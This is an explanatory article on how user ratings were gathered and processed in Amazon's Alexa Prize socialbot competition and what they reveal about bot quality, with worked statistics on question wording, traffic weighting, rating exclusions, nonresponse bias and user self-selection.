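# User ratings in the Amazon Alexa Prize socialbot competition: how they were collected and what they show about system quality

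## The competition and how its winners were chosen

The Alexa Prize was a university competition in which student teams built chatbots for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and members of the public talked to them at home. Amazon held the contest for open conversation five times, with winners in 2017, 2018, 2020, 2021 and 2023, and called the chatbots socialbots. Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018), most of them at Amazon, explained in *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* that the company adopted the word partly because "chatbot" had no agreed meaning. A socialbot had to keep up a conversation about films, sport, politics or whatever else the user raised, rather than complete a task such as setting a timer. Amazon's software turned the user's speech into text, the team's software composed a reply, and Alexa's synthetic voice spoke it.

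Amazon (2016) announced the first contest on 29 September 2016. The best team would share $500,000, and its university would receive another $1 million if the socialbot could converse "coherently and engagingly with humans for 20 minutes". Rohit Prasad, then Alexa's head scientist, called such a conversation at least five times more advanced than the state of the art. The announcement attached no rating to the goal, and Amazon still described it as 20 minutes of conversation in *2018 Alexa Prize winner is the University of California Davis* (2018). By May 2020, in *Five Alexa Prize finalists announced* (2020), Amazon also asked for a score of 4.0 out of 5, and the goal kept that form until the last edition.

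### Why Amazon asked for a rating

Open conversation has no obvious measure of success, unlike flight booking, where one can count the bookings. Existing automatic measures compared the words of a reply with those of a reference reply, but a good answer to an open question may share almost no words with the reference. Venkatesh and colleagues cited earlier work showing that these measures agreed weakly or not at all with human judgement.

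That left people as the judges. In the best-known test of this kind, the Turing test, a judge talks to a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a human or a machine. Venkatesh and colleagues gave three reasons against using it. First, a machine has access to far more knowledge than a person, so it may be enjoyable to talk to even if its replies do not resemble a person's. Second, the test rewards evasion, because a bot can pass by saying little of substance while its builders avoid the harder work of finding relevant and interesting things for it to say. Third, the judge is trying to unmask the machine when they should be assessing the conversation.

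Evasion may also be a problem with ratings, since users may enjoy a well-rehearsed script on a handful of subjects. Venkatesh and colleagues measured the breadth of each bot's topics with that possibility in mind. But a bot that is rated doesn't have to imitate a person. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, 2018), Amazon's account of the first season, stressed that Alexa users knew they were talking to a machine. When the conversation ended, Alexa asked the user for a rating of one to five stars. In 2017, the rating was for how the user felt about speaking with the socialbot again.

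### The arithmetic of ratings

The five-star rating is a Likert scale, a fixed set of ordered answers people use to report an opinion. Most of the researchers' analysis of these ratings uses the mean, the standard deviation and the correlation, which can all be illustrated with five invented conversations. Suppose users rate the conversations 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the conversations last 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5 minutes, respectively.

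The mean rating is the sum of the ratings divided by the number of ratings, 15 / 5 = 3. Taking a mean assumes that users treat the step from one star to two as equal to the step from four to five.

The standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread around their mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, which is 3 here: √((4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 5) = √2, or about 1.4.

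Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from -1 to 1. In the example, the longer conversations mostly have higher ratings, and the correlation between length and rating is 0.8. It would be 1 if the five points lay on a rising straight line, and about 0 if ratings had no tendency to rise or fall with length.

Real ratings varied at least as much as the invented ones. In the first season, their standard deviation across all the socialbots was 1.5, according to Venkatesh and colleagues. The maximum on this scale is 2, which would require half the users to give one star and the other half five. A single rating is therefore very weak evidence of a bot's quality, and Amazon averaged ratings over many conversations.

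In the same season, more than a thousand Amazon employees volunteered to talk to the fifteen competing bots and rate how coherent and engaging the conversations were. The bots were allocated to them randomly and anonymously, as they were to the public. Ram and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the employees' ranking of the bots and the public's, although the employees' average rating was 20% lower. The correlation is based on each bot's average over many conversations, so it does not measure how closely two people would agree about one conversation.

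### One season from beta to final

According to Amazon's *SocialBot Grand Challenge Rules*, the last edition ran from November 2022 to August 2023. Amazon could admit up to ten teams. It admitted nine and gave each university a $250,000 research grant. The students had until the end of January to build their socialbots. Amazon then checked, among other things, how the bots handled sensitive and inappropriate topics.

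Amazon employees were the first to rate the bots, in a closed beta from 13 February to 3 March 2023. Amazon could set conditions for a bot to leave the beta and reach users outside the company, including a minimum mean rating, reliable operation and a working filter for offensive content.

During the initial feedback period, from 6 March to 5 May, any Alexa user in the United States could ask for a conversation. Alexa connected the user to one of the bots and could identify the team only after the user had given a rating. The students saw their ratings and kept changing their bots. Amazon could again require a minimum mean rating to enter the next phase. All nine teams advanced, as Johnston, Flagg and colleagues (2023) report in *Advancing Open Domain Dialog*, Amazon's paper on the season.

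The semifinals ran from 8 May to 23 June. Users took part as before, but their ratings now decided which teams advanced. Only ratings from the last fourteen days counted toward the deciding average. Since teams could keep improving their bots throughout, this late window came closer to measuring the bot that would appear in the final than an average over all seven weeks. Teams also knew when ratings mattered most. Johnston and colleagues describe teams that spent part of the semifinals on screen displays and the underlying software, then turned back to user satisfaction as the last fourteen days approached. The average therefore measured the versions that teams ran while they were trying hardest to please users.

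Amazon could also cap the number of ratings it counted from any one user, and it could discard ratings from people with several accounts, ratings from automated scripts, and any others it thought would damage the integrity of the result. Teams could not rate any socialbot in the contest or pay others to do so.

From 3 to 21 July, the public gave one more round of feedback on the finalists. These ratings were meant to guide the teams and did not count toward the scoring. The final was held on 2 August and was closed to the public.

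### Places won and places given

The two bots with the highest average user ratings over fourteen days qualified for the 2023 final, with ties broken by average session length. Amazon could fill up to three more places at its discretion, based on relevance, coherence, interestingness, speed and scientific merit. It could choose a bot that had missed the semifinals. Five teams reached the final, so at most two of them qualified on ratings alone.

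Earlier competitions divided the final places differently between user ratings and Amazon's own selection. In 2017, two of the three finalists qualified on average user ratings alone. Amazon chose the third using the employees' ratings, measurements of the semifinal conversations and a review of the teams' technical papers by senior Alexa scientists. In 2020, the three teams with the highest user ratings qualified, and Amazon added two "wildcard" teams. Hakkani-Tür, a scientist at Amazon, listed the criteria for the wildcards in the introduction to that year's proceedings, *Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge*: user ratings, the depth and breadth of topics, the appropriateness and accuracy of responses, and scientific merit. The 2021 competition again had three finalists chosen on ratings and two wildcards.

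| Edition | Winner | University | Final places won on ratings | Final places filled by Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sounding Board | University of Washington | 2 | 1 |
| 2018 | Gunrock | University of California, Davis | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |
| 2020 | Emora | Emory University | 3 | 2 |
| 2021 | Alquist | Czech Technical University | 3 | 2 |
| 2023 | GauchoChat | University of California, Santa Barbara | 2 | 3 |

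### The final and its score

In the final, Amazon replaced the public with people it had chosen. Interactors talked with the socialbots, and judges scored the conversations. Every bot spoke to the same number of interactors, and Amazon did not tell the judges which bot they were hearing. After each conversation, every judge gave one or more scores from 1 to 5 on factors such as relevance, coherence and interestingness. Amazon could also let a live or online audience score the conversations on the same factors.

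The ranking came from a composite score. Its core was the judges' mean rating over all the conversations. If Amazon chose, it could add the bot's fourteen-day semifinal average from the public, with the weight of a single judge, and the mean audience score, also with the weight of a single judge. For a panel of *n* judges whose mean scores for a bot are *m*₁ to *m*ₙ, with a public average *u* and no audience, this comes to

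composite = (*m*₁ + … + *m*ₙ + *u*) / (*n* + 1).

If three judges gave a bot mean scores of 3.1, 3.4 and 3.7 and the public average was 3.5, the bot would score 3.40 from the judges alone and 3.43 with the public included. The public average would have to rise by 0.4 to raise the combined score by 0.1. Public ratings therefore had a large influence on which bots reached the final, but at most a small influence on which one won.

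To earn the $1 million grant, the winning bot needed a composite score of at least 4.0, and at least two-thirds of its conversations with the interactors had to last 20 minutes or more. The 2023 rules required only that these conversations last that long, but Amazon's announcements described a harder condition, that the judges find two-thirds of the conversations coherent and engaging for 20 minutes. The judges' scores counted most in the composite, although Amazon's overview to those rules and Johnston and colleagues both describe the 4.0 as a rating from users.

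It matters whether a rating came from the public or the judges, because the two measured different things. Members of the public rated their own conversations, on subjects they had helped choose, and could stop at any time, while judges rated conversations held by someone else, whose job was to keep talking. The difference shows in how long the conversations lasted. In 2017, half of the public's conversations with the three finalists lasted less than 1 minute 53 seconds, and only one in ten went beyond 8 minutes 8 seconds. In that year's final, according to Amazon, Sounding Board's conversations lasted 10 minutes 22 seconds on average.

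The finals results also suggest that the two instruments could rank bots differently. *Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge Year IV* (Hakkani-Tür, 2021) reports that Emory, Stanford and the University of California, Santa Cruz had the highest average ratings from the public in the 2021 semifinals. Czech Technical University and the University at Buffalo entered the finals as wildcards. Czech Technical University won, Stanford came second and Buffalo came third, while Emory and Santa Cruz finished outside the top three. A year earlier, Stanford had taken second place as a wildcard.

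This is suggestive, but weaker evidence than it looks. Teams could keep developing their bots during the month between the 2021 semifinals and the final, so the judges may have judged better versions of the wildcard bots. With only five finalists, a small shift in scores can also change the ranking.

### The unclaimed grant and what came next

No team ever won the $1 million. Amazon confirmed after the 2021 edition, in *Advancing the field of conversational AI with the Alexa Prize*, that nobody had yet reached the goal. Alquist won that year with a score of 3.28 and conversations averaging 14 minutes 14 seconds, both below the targets. Emora had come closer on score in 2020, with 3.81 according to its makers in Emory NLP's *Alexa Prize Winner 2020* (2020). Amazon reported in *SocialBot Grand Challenge 2022* that no team met the benchmark in 2023 either.

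By then Amazon had also cut the first prize for overall performance to $250,000, half of what the winning team had shared in 2017 and in 2020, and added a prize of the same size for the best science. Stanford's team won the science prize in 2023. A panel of scientists chose the winner based on presentations and answers to questions, and did not use the public's ratings or the judges' scores from the final. Any team that completed the semifinals was eligible.

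Amazon's university competition moved to a different subject, though Amazon seems never to have announced an end to the Alexa Prize. In 2024 it invited student teams to a Trusted AI Challenge on the security of language models that write code, with applications due by 1 September, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Call for Applications* (2024). Some teams would strengthen the models while others attacked them. The contest was held as the Amazon Nova AI Challenge. Czech Technical University (2025), whose team had entered every socialbot edition, treated it as the same competition under a new name. According to the University of Washington, ten teams met in Seattle in February 2026 to begin the second year, and their task was to build AI agents for complex and secure software development.

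## Collecting a rating from a user

A conversation with a socialbot usually began when someone said "Alexa, let's chat". Alexa also accepted looser requests, such as "can we discuss politics". In 2023 the official phrase became "Alexa, open Alexa Prize", but more general requests for a chat still worked. Johnston and colleagues report that Carnegie Mellon's team found users who gave the official phrase were generally much less likely to leave early than those who made a looser request. Some of the latter may not have known they were about to talk to a socialbot.

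Users reached all the bots through a single entry point. There were fifteen bots in 2017, and Amazon did not want users to have to find and keep track of each one. According to Ram and colleagues, the shared entry point also let Amazon pick a bot at random and withhold its name, so that the ratings would be unbiased. A user who knew that a bot came from the local university, for example, might have rated it higher.

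Before the bot spoke, Alexa read a short introduction. In the version from the public launch in May 2017, Alexa welcomed the user to the "Alexa Prize Beta", promised a socialbot from one of the universities, and finished with "When you're done chatting, say stop." Amazon wanted users to know that the bots were at an early stage, but it kept the message short because people might lose interest before the conversation started. It changed the wording between phases of the competition.

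The chosen bot then greeted the user with the line every team used, "Hi, this is an Alexa Prize socialbot". It also received a coded identifier for the user, which let it recognise returning users without revealing who they were. The user could not ask for the same bot again, because Alexa picked one at random each time.

Users could end the conversation at any point. Amazon's software then asked for a rating from 1 to 5 and invited a spoken comment. This software was separate from the teams' bots, so the students could not influence how the question was worded. Both answers were optional (*Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations*, 2020), and in 2017 fewer than half of the conversations received a rating (*Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation*, 2018).

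Teams received their ratings and transcripts of the comments every day. They could also see an anonymous leaderboard with average figures for every bot, so a team could see how far behind it was without knowing which rivals were ahead. Towards the end of the 2017 season, Amazon added daily report cards that broke the ratings down by topic.

Amazon's systems also took a bot offline if it stopped responding properly or said something offensive. The bot could not return for at least six hours. It collected no ratings while offline, so a team whose bot failed for a day lost data but could keep its average. Ratings are therefore a poor guide to reliability.

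### The wording of the question

People who worked with the ratings recorded different versions of the question. Amazon's version was "How do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" Ram and colleagues give this wording for 2017, and Amazon's papers on the next three competitions repeat it unchanged: *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018), *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize* (Gabriel, Liu and colleagues), and *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Fourth Alexa Prize* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2021). In 2017, at least, the question began with the scale, which ran from one to five stars.

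University researchers reported the rating question differently. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (Liang, Zou and Yu, 2020), which analysed conversations with Gunrock, the 2018 winner, gives it as "how likely would you talk to this social bot again?" According to both *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* and *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020), users in the 2017 competition said how much they would like to speak to the bot again.

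Amazon wrote the question and Alexa spoke it, so users probably heard Amazon's version. The other versions look like paraphrases, but readers who rely on the papers that use them will take the scores to be answers to the paraphrased question.

Under the 2023 rules, users instead rated the bot according to their "satisfaction with the conversation". This phrase describes the basis of the rating, not the wording of the question, so users may still have heard the old question that year.

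| Wording | Competition | Recorded by | What the user has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again? | 2017, 2018, 2020, 2021 | Amazon's papers on each competition | Their attitude to another conversation |
| How much would you like to speak to this socialbot again? | 2017 | *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot*; nearly the same in *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* | The strength of their wish for one |
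| How likely would you talk to this social bot again? | 2018 | Liang and colleagues | What they will probably do |
| Satisfaction with the conversation | 2023 | Amazon's rules | The conversation they have just had |

A user's satisfaction with a conversation and their likelihood of returning can easily differ. Someone who enjoyed the conversation but hardly ever talks to Alexa for fun might give 5 for satisfaction and 2 for likelihood of returning. Someone else might get a string of confused replies but be curious to see whether the students can fix the bot, and give 2 for satisfaction and 4 for likelihood. The same conversations could therefore get different average ratings depending on which question users were asked. No fixed correction would convert one average into the other, because the gap depends on who is answering.

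Amazon's usual question also did not explain what one star or five stars meant, so five could mean "I wouldn't mind" or "I can't wait". Because users could not choose to speak to "this socialbot" again, some may have answered about socialbots in general.

Khatri, Venkatesh and colleagues (2018), in *Alexa Prize*, describe the public's question in two ways. When they explain the procedure, they give the usual question, which asked how users felt about having another conversation. Later in the same article, they write that users rated how coherent and engaging the conversation was. Ram and colleagues attribute that second question to the Amazon employees who rated the bots separately from the public, so the article probably confused the two questions. If the public had answered the employees' question, their scores would have measured coherence and engagement rather than their feelings about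 another conversation.

Some evidence suggests that ratings depend on what people are told to judge. Venkatesh and colleagues recruited more than 2,000 Alexa users to rate conversations specifically for engagement. Over 10,000 conversations, these users gave an average rating of 2.4, compared with 3.0 from all Alexa users. The researchers suspected that people rate more harshly when they are paying close attention to how engaging a bot is.

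That is plausible, but the recruits may also have been a different kind of user. The employees gave lower ratings than the public, but they also answered a different question. Because both the people and the question changed in each comparison, neither shows how much the wording alone affected the score. Amazon could have measured this by randomly assigning two wordings to users from the same pool.

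By 2023 Amazon was also running two sister competitions: TaskBot, for assistants that helped people with jobs such as cooking and home repairs, and SimBot, for bots that carried out a user's instructions in a simulated 3D world. Users rated those bots too, but the prompt was different, so Johnston and colleagues at Amazon caution against comparing the ratings directly. For example, users did not necessarily like a TaskBot with an average of 3.8 more than a socialbot with an average of 3.5.

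### From a spoken answer to a number

A speech recognition error could do more harm in a rating than in the middle of a conversation, because the rating was often a single word and a mistake could turn a good score into a bad one. Amazon therefore used a recogniser tuned for ratings. In the 2017 semifinals, when two places in the final depended on the result, people also checked every rating by transcribing it by hand. This could correct a misheard answer, but it couldn't correct the rating of a user who had misunderstood the question and said "one" to mean first place.

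Amazon had planned to collect whole numbers. When it analysed the answers, it found that many users preferred fractions, such as "three and a half", so it changed the system to accept them. Keeping only the whole number would have lost information. If one user in ten gave a rating ending in a half, a bot's average would have fallen by 0.05.

Researchers' data did not necessarily include fractional ratings. Liang and colleagues studied 3,608 conversations from 2018, and their counts of ones, twos, threes, fours and fives add up to 3,608. Either someone had rounded the fractional ratings or left them out, or the sample contained none.

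For most of the competition's history, users could answer only by voice. After the 2023 semifinals, Amazon let users whose devices had screens tap a rating instead. The screen showed a shortened version of the question, and users didn't have to wait for Alexa to finish asking it. A follow-up question replaced the open invitation to comment. Users who gave a 4 or 5 could choose what they liked from a list that included "Funny" and "Understood me". Those who gave lower ratings could choose what would have made the chat more enjoyable, such as faster responses.

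Johnston and colleagues found that 45% of the conversations with a rating or comment then used the screen. The share of conversations longer than 30 seconds that received a rating rose from 45% to 55%. This gave the teams more ratings, but it also changed who gave them and what question they answered, so if a bot's average moved at that point, the bot itself was only one possible cause. The change came too late to affect the choice of finalists, but it affected the ratings they received in the weeks before the final.

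### Appeals and promotions

Amazon depended on unpaid volunteers, so it gave them a reason to give a rating. Early in the 2017 season, Amazon used the message at the end of a conversation to ask users to help the university teams improve. During the semifinals, it asked them to help evaluate the socialbots and select the finalists.

Users who are helping students may be generous, while users who are choosing a finalist may be stricter or take more care. It is hard to guess whether the new message raised or lowered the average ratings. Within each phase, users heard the same message whichever bot they had talked to, so it should not have favoured any team. But a rise or fall in ratings between the early phase and the semifinals could come partly from the change in message.

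Amazon also advertised the competition by email, on social media and on blogs. In 2018 it ran at least one large promotion in each phase and two in the semifinals, the second towards the end, when teams faced elimination. Khatri, Pan and colleagues write that these promotions were partly aimed at people who had never tried a socialbot. A successful promotion could therefore change the mix of users within days. Conversations totalled over 60,000 hours in the 2018 competition and over 240,000 hours in the next one, according to Gabriel and colleagues.

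### How many users each bot received

Alexa picked bots at random, but not always with equal odds. In the first months of the 2017 competition, the fifteen bots varied widely in quality, so Amazon sent more users to bots with higher average ratings to give users a good experience. It sent fewer to bots that could not handle heavy traffic, but every bot still got enough conversations to learn from. For the semifinals, Amazon switched to equal traffic.

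The weighting affects any average that pools the ratings of several bots. Suppose that there are two bots, that users give one an average of 2.5 and the other an average of 3.5, and that neither bot changes. If each receives half the users, the pooled mean is 3.0. If traffic is proportional to ratings, the weaker bot receives 2.5/6 of the users, or about 42%, and the stronger one receives 3.5/6, or about 58%. The pooled mean is then

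(2.5/6 × 2.5) + (3.5/6 × 3.5) = 18.5/6 ≈ 3.08.

The mean has risen by 0.08 although both bots are as good as before. With proportional traffic, the increase equals the variance of the bots' averages (their standard deviation squared) divided by the mean of those averages, which here is 0.25/3. The increase is zero when all the bots are equally good and grows as their averages spread further apart.

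If the better bot received 80% of the users, the pooled mean would rise further, to 3.3. Ram and colleagues report that Amazon's scheme gave users a significantly better average experience than a "pure pro rata" allocation would have, so it may have favored better bots more than proportionally.

Anyone who has each bot's average can easily fix this by giving every bot the same weight, regardless of how many users it had. In the example, this gives 3.0 however the traffic is divided. A published average "across all socialbots" is harder to interpret if readers aren't told whether it was taken over bots or over conversations.

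Unequal traffic affects a single bot's average much less. If Alexa assigns users at random, sending a bot twice as many users makes its average more precise without biasing it. But unequal traffic can distort comparisons between bots if their shares of traffic change at the same time as the audience. For example, a bot that received most of its users during a week of heavy promotion would be rated mostly by newcomers, while a rival might be rated mostly by regular users. Equal traffic in the semifinals kept this problem from affecting the choice of finalists.

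The bots that users liked in May still had an advantage in July because they had received more conversations to learn from. Teams that started poorly had less data to help them catch up.

Later competitions added other uses for the traffic. In 2020, Amazon sent a small share of users to the 2018 winner for comparison with the new bots. In 2021, a team could set aside some of its users for an experimental version of its bot, and Hu and colleagues report that all nine teams did so. Ratings from those conversations did not affect the ranking, so teams could try risky ideas, but the ranking did not reflect everything the public heard.

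In the 2023 rules, Amazon reserved the right to decide when and how often each bot was available, and warned teams that traffic might differ between bots.

### Ratings that Amazon could exclude

Random, anonymous assignment made cheating harder. A team's supporters could not choose its bot, and with nine bots on equal traffic they would reach it about once in nine attempts. But a determined supporter could keep trying, and if Amazon revealed the team's name after the rating, they could more easily recognise its bot the next time.

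The cap on ratings from any one user limited how much that user could change a bot's average. Suppose a bot has 1,000 ratings with an average of 3.4, and one admirer adds fifty ratings of 5. Without a cap, the average rises to 3.48. With a cap of two ratings per user, it stays at 3.40. Amazon set the limit at its own discretion, and it could discard ratings from second accounts and automated scripts, which would otherwise have been easy ways around the cap.

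When Amazon excluded a rating, it could also exclude the length of that conversation. Average conversation length broke ties between semifinalists, so a supporter whose ratings no longer counted could otherwise still have helped a team by having long conversations with its bot.

The rules also barred students on the teams from rating any bot in the contest, paying for ratings, trading ratings with other people, or offering the public prizes in return for ratings. Students could not use software to generate conversations, even unrated ones, or encourage anyone else to do any of these things. Amazon could disqualify a team if a member's friends or relatives tried to obtain ratings improperly.

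Amazon could discard ratings that it thought would damage the integrity of the result. It could also disregard ratings from conversations that broke its limits on material such as repeated jokes and quizzes. Its decisions were final.

Such wide discretion makes sense because the organisers could not foresee every trick, and cheats could have used an exact published threshold to work out how far they could go. But outsiders cannot check the result, because the rules did not define integrity and required teams to keep transcripts and other data about users' conversations confidential. A semifinal average was therefore Amazon's figure after any exclusions, and it could differ from the average a team would have calculated from its own daily ratings.

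## Allowing for who gives a rating and why

An average rating describes only the users who answered Alexa's question, and they were often a minority. In 2017, fewer than half of conversations received a rating, and Heriot-Watt University's team had ratings for over 100,000 of its more than 200,000 conversations, according to *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation*. *Sounding Board* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) reports that users rated 43% of the 2017 winner's 160,210 conversations between 24 November and 24 December. *Athena 2.0* (Juraska, Bowden and colleagues, 2021) reports that only about 20% of users gave a rating in 2021 to Athena, a finalist from the University of California, Santa Cruz.

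These figures do not show a trend, because the teams counted differently. Fang and colleagues left out conversations of fewer than three turns, while Juraska and colleagues give a share of users. Amazon's 45% for 2023, from before on-screen ratings were introduced, covered only conversations longer than 30 seconds.

### How missing ratings distort an average

Suppose two bots each talk to 100 people. For each bot, 50 users are pleased and would rate it 4.5, and the other 50 are displeased and would rate it 1.5. If everyone gave a rating, both bots would average 3.0. But 80% of bot A's pleased users give a rating and only 20% of its displeased users do, while half of each group rates bot B.

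| | Pleased users who answer | Displeased users who answer | Observed mean | Mean if everyone answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot A | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Bot B | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Bot A appears almost a full point better, although users liked the two bots equally. Comparing response rates would not reveal the error, because 50 of 100 users rated each bot.

The size of the error follows from a short formula. Let *y* be the rating a user would give and *p* the chance that this user gives it, with averages *ȳ* and *p̄* over all users. Then, in a large sample,

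observed mean − true mean = cov(*p*, *y*) / *p̄*.

The covariance, cov(*p*, *y*), is the average of (*p* − *p̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) over all users. It is positive when people who would give high ratings are more likely to answer. For Bot A's pleased users, the chance of answering is 0.3 above average and the rating is 1.5 above average. For its displeased users, both are below average by the same amounts. The product is 0.45 for every user, so the covariance is also 0.45. Dividing it by the average chance of answering, 0.5, gives the error of 0.9.

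A low response rate does not by itself bias the average. If 20% of the pleased users and 20% of the displeased users answered, the expected average would still be 3.0. If 90% of the pleased users and 60% of the displeased users answered, the response rate would rise to 75%, but the expected average would be 3.3.

### How large the error could be

For real users the chances in the formula are unknown. However, the scale stops at 1 and 5, which limits how far the missing ratings can move the average. If a share *r* of users answer and their mean is *m*, the true mean must lie between

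*rm* + (1 − *r*) × 1 and *rm* + (1 − *r*) × 5.

If half the ratings are missing and the observed mean is 3.5, the true mean could be anywhere from 2.25, if all the users who didn't rate would have given 1, to 4.25, if they would all have given 5. Sounding Board had a mean of 3.65 with 43% of conversations rated, so its true mean could be from about 2.1 to 4.4.

The gap between the bounds is 4(1 − *r*), so it depends only on the response rate, *r*. At the same response rate, Athena's bounds would be just as wide with 380 rated conversations as with the roughly 38,000 it collected in 2021, although the smaller sample would have more random error.

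These bounds are too wide to rank bots. If bots A and B have the same response rate *r*, A is certainly better only if its observed mean is higher by more than 4(1 − *r*) / *r*. That is four points, the whole length of the scale, at a response rate of 50%, and still one point at 80%.

Narrower bounds require an assumption about the users who gave no rating. If their mean rating would have been within one point of the raters' mean, an observed mean of 3.5 with half the ratings missing would imply a true mean between 3.0 and 4.0. The one-point limit is a judgement, because these users left no ratings to check it against.

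Raising the response rate also helps. On-screen ratings lifted Amazon's rate to 55% and narrowed the gap between the bounds from 2.2 points to 1.8. But *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* mentions caps on how often an agent may ask for feedback, because frequent surveys annoy users.

### Which users stayed silent

The Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA) entered a bot in the 2017 competition. Its team's report, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017), argues that ignoring unrated conversations "inevitably biases" the evaluation, because users who gave no score had probably disliked the bot or expected something else from it, such as music, games or quizzes. If so, the published averages were too high.

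This is plausible, since a user who has had enough can close the application before answering. But the team inferred it without ratings from the users who didn't answer, and annoyance can also motivate people to answer. The MILA team suggested asking outside annotators to score every conversation, which would fill the gaps, but with the opinions of people who had not taken part.

A later Amazon experiment offers some evidence about which users give ratings. In *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations*, Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues (2022) studied an experimental conversational agent, which they do not identify as an Alexa Prize bot. The agent told 760 users that it had been to "a fun party in the cloud" and asked if they wanted to hear about it. Of the 532 who accepted, 233 (44%) later rated the conversation, and their ratings averaged 3.63. Of the 228 who declined, 74 (32%)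 rated it, and their ratings averaged 3.0.

The people who went along with the agent's suggestion were therefore both more likely to rate and more generous when they did, which is the pattern that pushes an average up. The effect here was small. The 307 ratings average 3.48. If the silent users in each group would have rated like the others in their group, the average for all 760 would be

(532 × 3.63 + 228 × 3.0) / 760 ≈ 3.44.

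This correction, called weighting, removes only the bias caused by the difference between the two groups. If unhappy story listeners were less likely to answer than happy ones, the true average would be even lower, but these figures are not enough to calculate how much lower.

### Who talked to the socialbots

Everyone who rated a socialbot had first started a conversation with one, usually on purpose. *Entertaining and Opinionated but Too Controlling* (Bowden, Juraska and colleagues, 2019), a study of Santa Cruz's 2018 bot, describes people using their own Alexa devices at home. Nobody paid or trained them to rate conversations. *Let's Chat* (Soper, Pacquetet and colleagues, 2022) covers 8,650 conversations between one 2021 finalist and English speakers in the United States. Users averaged 1.1 conversations each, so most appeared in the data once.

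The raters had selected themselves, since someone who finds chatting with a machine silly would rarely ask for a socialbot and so would rarely rate one. Soper and colleagues found that 65% of users' queries were social, such as requests for the bot's opinions or personal stories. They contrast this with earlier interviews, in which people considered social conversation less relevant when talking to computers, and conclude that the preference depends on the situation. Self-selection could explain part of the difference, because their users had asked for a chat. An average rating of 3.5 therefore reflects only people willing to try a socialbot, and Alexa owners in general might have given lower ratings.

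Juraska and colleagues report that people often reached the socialbots by accident, which led to many conversations of only one or two turns, and that some of these people still gave a rating. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* reports that Sounding Board's developers read through short conversations and concluded that most had started because Alexa misheard a request.

Researchers usually removed such conversations, but they used different cutoffs. Sounding Board's team required at least three turns from the user. The Amazon study of speech sentiment kept conversations of 5 to 50 utterances. Heriot-Watt's team removed about 14% of its data by dropping the shortest conversations and the longest, some of which came from users who kept repeating themselves.

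Requiring a minimum conversation length excludes accidental conversations, but it also excludes people who left because they disliked the bot's opening line. A bot with a terrible opening could therefore have a higher average rating after the filter than before it.

The MILA team thought that scores probably depended on whether the user was an adult or a child, and on whether one person was talking or several were taking turns. Both effects are plausible, but their size and direction are unknown. In a shorter account of the same work, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)*, Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2018) expected more children among their users in late July and early August, during the American summer holidays, than in mid-August, when schools were starting to reopen. They based this on the calendar and had no record of users' ages.

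### What users expected

Two people can have the same conversation and rate it differently because they wanted different things. Venkatesh and colleagues noticed that some users expected accurate answers to questions, while others wanted a friendly listener. Users also differed in how capable they expected a conversational agent to be. Bowden and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often expected too much of Alexa and ran into errors as a result. That research concerned the ordinary assistant, but socialbots used the same devices and voice.

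Soper and colleagues studied users' expectations by looking at what they said to the bot rather than asking them what they wanted. They classed 65% of queries as social and 35% as functional, meaning that the user wanted information ("Who directed Jurassic Park?") or asked the bot to do something ("Can you sing please?"). In 38.9% of conversations, the user addressed the bot as "Alexa" at least once, often to get its attention after a misunderstanding, as they would with the Alexa assistant.

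Functional queries were associated with higher average ratings than social ones. Users may prefer to use a machine for practical purposes, but Soper and colleagues also suggest that the bot may have handled these queries better, or that users had formed their expectations on other bots. The ratings alone cannot show whether the difference reflects users' tastes or the bot's quality, because users chose their own questions.

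Users' expectations could also change during a season. Serban and colleagues thought that users in July 2017 had few fixed ideas about socialbots. By mid-August many had talked to several and might have learned to expect games, or conversation on a favourite topic. An unchanged bot's ratings could then fall or rise because talking to its rivals had changed what users expected.

### Mood and personality

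Ratings differed greatly with users' mood. According to *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot*, Carnegie Mellon's Tartan team found that users it classed as in a great mood gave ratings 1.4 points higher on average than users it classed as unhappy. Another team found that people who cursed more gave lower ratings. These differences shouldn't be attributed entirely to the users, since a bad conversation can ruin a mood and provoke swearing.

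A user's personality is harder for a bot to change within a few minutes. Sounding Board asked some users questions adapted from a short psychological questionnaire on openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. It raised or lowered a score by one for each answer, then told the user which Disney character they resembled.

Fang and colleagues found that extraverted, agreeable and open users tended to give higher ratings. After allowing for conversation length, the correlation with the rating was 0.199 for extraversion and 0.108 for openness. Extraversion therefore accounts for about 4% (0.199 squared) of the variation in ratings that length leaves unexplained. Fang and colleagues advised taking these results "with a grain of salt", because the personality questionnaire is not perfectly reliable and people may answer carelessly in a casual chat.

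The party story told by Amazon's experimental agent had the same purpose. It contained four questions about extraversion, such as whether the user liked talking to many people at parties, and two about agreeableness, such as whether the user would have checked on a guest who looked sad. Among the 195 users who rated the conversation and gave usable answers, more agreeable people gave significantly higher ratings. Extraverts also tended to give higher ratings, but this could have been chance. Together, the two traits explained 4.5% of the variation in ratings.

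Papangelis and colleagues had first compared the story with a standard survey, using 96 online participants. Scores from the story accounted for 67% of the variation in survey scores for extraversion, but only 32% for agreeableness. Crude measurement usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is, so agreeableness may matter more than the 4.5% suggests. But only people who agreed to hear the story answered the questions, and they were unusually agreeable.

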